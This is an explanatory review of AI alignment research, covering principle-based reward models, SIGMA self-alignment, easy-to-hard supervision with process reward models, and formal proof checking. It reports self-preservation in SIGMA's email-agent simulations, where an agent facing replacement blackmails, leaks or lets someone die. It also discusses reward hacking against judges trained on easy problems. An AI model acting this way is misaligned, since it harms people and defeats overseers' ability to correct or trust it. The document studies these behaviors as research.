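In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA returned to human feedback, starting with written comments from more than 7,000 people on pairs of model answers. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the code in an answer is readable. The team kept only the judgments on which all of an answer's commenters broadly agreed, about 33,000 out of 1.2 million. Their reward model takes a question, an answer and one principle, and its score is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no."

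They also made PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons with human labels. RewardAnything scored 73.5% on it and NVIDIA's model scored 91.6%, though NVIDIA's has 70 billion parameters and would probably have had an advantage anyway. A conventional reward model that NVIDIA trained on similar data is a more informative comparison, and it scored 89.5% without seeing any principles. The difference between NVIDIA's two models is about ten comparisons, so a model can do very well on PrincipleBench just by recognizing the better answer.

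The principles made more difference on JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a reward model can recognize correct answers. Scores were 76.3% with the principles and 68.9% without them. Wang and colleagues then used a version that reasons before scoring to train a language model, whose score on a hard conversation benchmark rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the conventional reward model raised it only to 47.5, but that reward model couldn't reason first, so some of the difference may have come from the reasoning rather than the principles.

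### SIGMA and the return of self-alignment

The closest recent successor to SELF-ALIGN is *SIGMA* (2026), by Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. They cite both 2023 papers among earlier attempts to align models with written principles, and argue that such methods still depend on human-supplied prompts, stronger models or a separately trained reward model. SELF-ALIGN did need seed prompts, and SALMON did need a reward model.

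SIGMA starts with a short list of subject areas and risks and a document describing how the model should behave. The model writes moral dilemmas in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether an AI agent has permission to act. It writes a checklist for grading each answer, checks its own work, and then trains on answers it has graded.

The training used only single questions and answers, but the model also behaved better as an agent. In one set of simulations, an AI agent that handles email learns that it is about to be replaced, and can resort to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die. The rate of such behavior fell from 79% to 4%. A version of Constitutional AI that the team built for comparison did less well. The team did not test SELF-ALIGN or SALMON.

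In 2023, Gan and his coauthors designed SELF-ALIGN to remove the internal thoughts before fine-tuning. SIGMA's model learned to reason about the rules before answering, and when the researchers turned this reasoning off, its misbehavior in the email simulations rose from 4% to 38%. Removing the thoughts may therefore have made Dromedary behave worse, although LLaMA-65B was much weaker at reasoning than the models of 2026.

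SALMON chose most of its principles at random for each question, and suggested that some tasks might need their own rules. SIGMA's results support this. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and graded answers only against the general document, the model complied with harmful requests slightly more than before training. Adding the checklists for individual dilemmas reversed this.

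They also varied the document, an experiment that the SELF-ALIGN team had left for later. Principles with explanations worked better than bare titles. A document with only safety principles reduced misbehavior the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 77 to 67.

SIGMA is less ambitious than SELF-ALIGN in that it improves an existing assistant instead of creating one from a base model. It starts with Qwen 3.6-27B, whose developers had already trained it to follow instructions and reason. Zhang and colleagues warn that training could reinforce any flawed or narrow values in the document, because the model grades itself by its own reading of the text.

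## Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

SELF-ALIGN reduced the human supervision a model needs, but people could still read and judge Dromedary's answers. People can no longer do this once AI systems take on problems that nobody can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* how developers could keep improving a system at that point. Gan shared the senior role with Yang and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon. An OpenAI grant program for research on supervising superhuman AI helped pay for the work.

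Sun and colleagues propose that people supervise a model only on easy problems, where their supervision is reliable, and count on the model to apply what it learns to harder ones. The hard problems come without solutions. They compare this to having many solved problems alongside major unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

OpenAI researchers had studied a different version of the same problem in 2023, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They had a weak model label hard tasks, mistakes included, and tested whether a stronger model trained on those labels could outperform the weak one. In the easy-to-hard setting, the model instead trains on correct answers to easy problems and gets none for hard ones. It may then learn tricks that fail on harder problems, whereas the risk with a weak model's labels is that the stronger model may learn their errors.

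### A judge trained on easy problems

The team used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They tested on MATH500, a standard selection of 500 of the problems, 238 easy and 262 hard.

Gan and his colleagues began with Llemma, a language model for mathematics, in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to easy problems to produce a generator, the model that writes solutions. They then trained a process reward model on solutions to easy problems, with each step marked right or wrong. Finally, the generator wrote solutions to hard problems and the reward model scored them, although its training had included no marked solutions at that level.

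The method relies on solutions being easier to check than to produce. Finding the right line of algebra in a level 5 problem may take ingenuity, but checking that it follows from the previous line may take about the same skill as it does in a level 2 problem.

The team ran the method on two training sets. In the first, people had marked the steps of solutions written by GPT-4. In the second, ChatGPT had written the solutions, and an automatic method called Math-Shepherd had marked each step by checking whether attempts continuing from it reached the correct final answer. The second set gave better results in reinforcement learning, so the "human supervision" behind those results consisted mostly of known answers.

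One way to use the scores is weighted voting. The generator writes many solutions to the same problem. In an ordinary majority vote, the most common final answer wins. In weighted voting, each solution counts for as much as the reward model thinks it is worth:

total for an answer = sum, over the solutions that reach it, of (step 1 score × step 2 score × …)

Here is an invented example with five solutions of three steps each.

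| Solution | Final answer | Step scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |

A majority vote picks 12 over 18, three to two. But the three solutions that reach 12 share a doubtful last step, and because the step scores are multiplied, one low score pulls down the score for the whole solution. The totals are 0.52 for 12 and 1.30 for 18, so 18 wins.

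The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the reward model's scores train the generator. After training, the generator needs only one attempt at each problem.

### What the scores show

The 34-billion-parameter model answered 52.5% of MATH500 correctly with weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem. Models of the same size got 43% to 46% with a plain majority vote over 256 solutions, even when the team fine-tuned them on all five levels. The comparison is inexact because the numbers of samples differ, but the reward model probably accounts for most of the gap. Sun and colleagues also found that the reward model's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

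They also paired a 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 34-billion-parameter generator, and the smaller model still improved the larger one's answers. Of the paper's results, this is the closest to the situation it addresses, where the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. However, voting can only select an answer that the generator has already found.

The main result for reinforcement learning is weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.0% of the 500 test problems, only five more problems than the previous best model, which scored 33.0% and was trained on problems of every level. The breakdown by difficulty in the table raises a bigger doubt. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and DPO is a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. All runs used the ChatGPT-written solutions, and the last three columns give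 the percentage of problems solved.

| Training of the 7B model | Answers supplied for | Process reward model | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Easy problems | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | All problems | – | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| PPO on easy problems | Easy problems | No | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO on all problems | All problems | No | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
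| PPO on all problems | Easy problems | Yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on easy problems | Easy problems | Yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on all problems | Easy problems | Yes | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| DPO on all problems | All problems | Yes | 47.9 | 12.2 | 29.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%, or 23 more problems solved. The score on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of three problems out of 262 that could easily be chance. DPO reached the same scores without training on any hard problems, so it's doubtful that the reward model's feedback on hard problems helped the generator.

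The run with human-marked steps looks a little better, with the hard score rising from 12.2% to 14.9%, or seven problems, but the easy score rose by 41 problems. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the model on the kind of problem that came with answers, so the argument that training on easy problems helps with hard ones depends on the voting results.

Sun and colleagues emphasize that supervision on easy problems alone can beat supervision on all problems. In their table, PPO did slightly worse when the team also supplied answers to the hard problems. But the model solved only about one hard problem in seven, so it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from, and some of its correct answers would have rested on bad reasoning. The full supervision they tested may just have been a poor way to use hard problems with a small model.

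The team repeated a simplified version of the voting half of the experiment on programming. They trained Code Llama and a reward model on introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding exercises, and used the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs. It judged only whole programs because there were no marked steps. On interview-level problems, the larger model's success rate was 10.7% with this method, compared with 6.0% when it wrote one program in the usual way. The difference is 14 problems out of 300, which is probably more than chance. On competition problems, the rate rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

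### Exploiting the judge

A reward model trained on easy problems will probably make more mistakes on hard ones, which leaves more room for reward hacking. There are hints of this in the results. Weighted voting did better than taking the highest-scoring solution, although earlier researchers had found little difference. Sun and colleagues suspect that the reward model was less reliable on hard problems and that choosing the top-scoring solution over-optimized against it. Voting gives some protection, since one solution with a mistakenly high score still has to outweigh all the others.

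The DPO results are harder to interpret. When the team added hard problems graded only by the reward model, the score on hard problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%. Reward hacking could explain part of the drop but not all of it, because the score was also low, at 12.2%, when the team supplied correct answers to the hard problems. PPO used the same kind of reward model on the same problems and showed no such drop.

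Even if the judge is reliable, the method has a practical limitation. The team decided when to stop each training run by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so known answers to hard problems still played a small part. Developers working on unsolved problems would have no such check and might not notice when higher scores no longer meant better solutions.

### Later tests of transfer

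Researchers still disagree about how well training on easy problems transfers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that part of the trouble lies in letting people decide what counts as hard. They measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, with a formula that exam designers use for students:

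P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model's ability − question's difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Fitting the formula to all the results at once estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model. These difficulties correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. In MATH, for example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had almost no correlation with difficulty for the models (−0.08).

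Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that training on a narrow range of difficulty is risky.

This is a warning about fine-tuning a generator on easy problems. It doesn't contradict the 2024 paper's main claim, which is about reward models, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge the distinction. Their training groups were also small, about 130 questions each for MATH, which alone could explain some of the weak transfer.

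*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) supports the 2024 paper more directly. The researchers trained Qwen models on simpler planning tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the complex tasks, and reinforcement learning worked best. Scores still fell as the tasks got harder. Transfer almost vanished or turned negative when the researchers changed how they presented a procedure instead of how complex it was. Training on easy tasks therefore seems more likely to help when the hard task is a longer version of the easy one.

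The easy-to-hard method needs a second model to judge the generator's solutions. In 2025, Gan, Cox and colleagues presented Satori, a 7-billion-parameter model meant to search for and check solutions on its own. A short round of fine-tuning taught it a format in which it can continue a line of reasoning, reflect on what it has written or try a different approach. Large-scale reinforcement learning then taught it to use these options well. The team reported leading scores on mathematics tests and good transfer to other subjects. Satori doesn't settle whether supervision on easy problems is enough for hard ones, which the team did not set out to test.

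### The Riemann hypothesis and problems without a checker

AI has since helped solve problems of the kind that Sun and colleagues could only simulate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the proof the next day. OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem, Navier-Stokes, in September, and had also written its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

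Little is known about the training behind the Riemann proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a *Quanta Magazine* account that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work. This describes how an expert used the model but not how Anthropic trained it. There is no evidence that the easy-to-hard method contributed.

The proof does show another way around the problem of supervision. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that it ran to more than 250,000 pages in written form, so nobody could have marked it step by step. Instead, experts carefully vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked that the proof was valid. A proof checker does the job that Sun and colleagues gave to their reward model, but it doesn't become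 less reliable as proofs get harder. For mathematics that someone can express in Lean, developers don't need to rely on a reward model trained on easy problems to judge hard ones.

The method would matter more where no such checker exists, for example in judging whether a policy is fair or a long report is misleading. Success in mathematics may be a poor guide to those cases. A hard ethical question often isn't a longer version of an easy one, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the answer. Sun and colleagues list their focus on particular reasoning tasks among the paper's limitations. In the spirit of their method, people could break a long argument into steps and check each one. That should help with a misleading report, but less with a conflict of values, where every step may be sound but people disagree about which values matter most.

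Opinion was just as divided over how far the Riemann result generalizes. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raised the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Even Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't cover contested value judgments, which would also be hard to study by the 2024 method. Sun and colleagues could measure success on hard problems because MATH has an answer key for all five levels. A researcher could train a reward model on moral questions that nearly everyone answers alike and then apply it to disputed ones, but would have no agreed answers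 to score it against.
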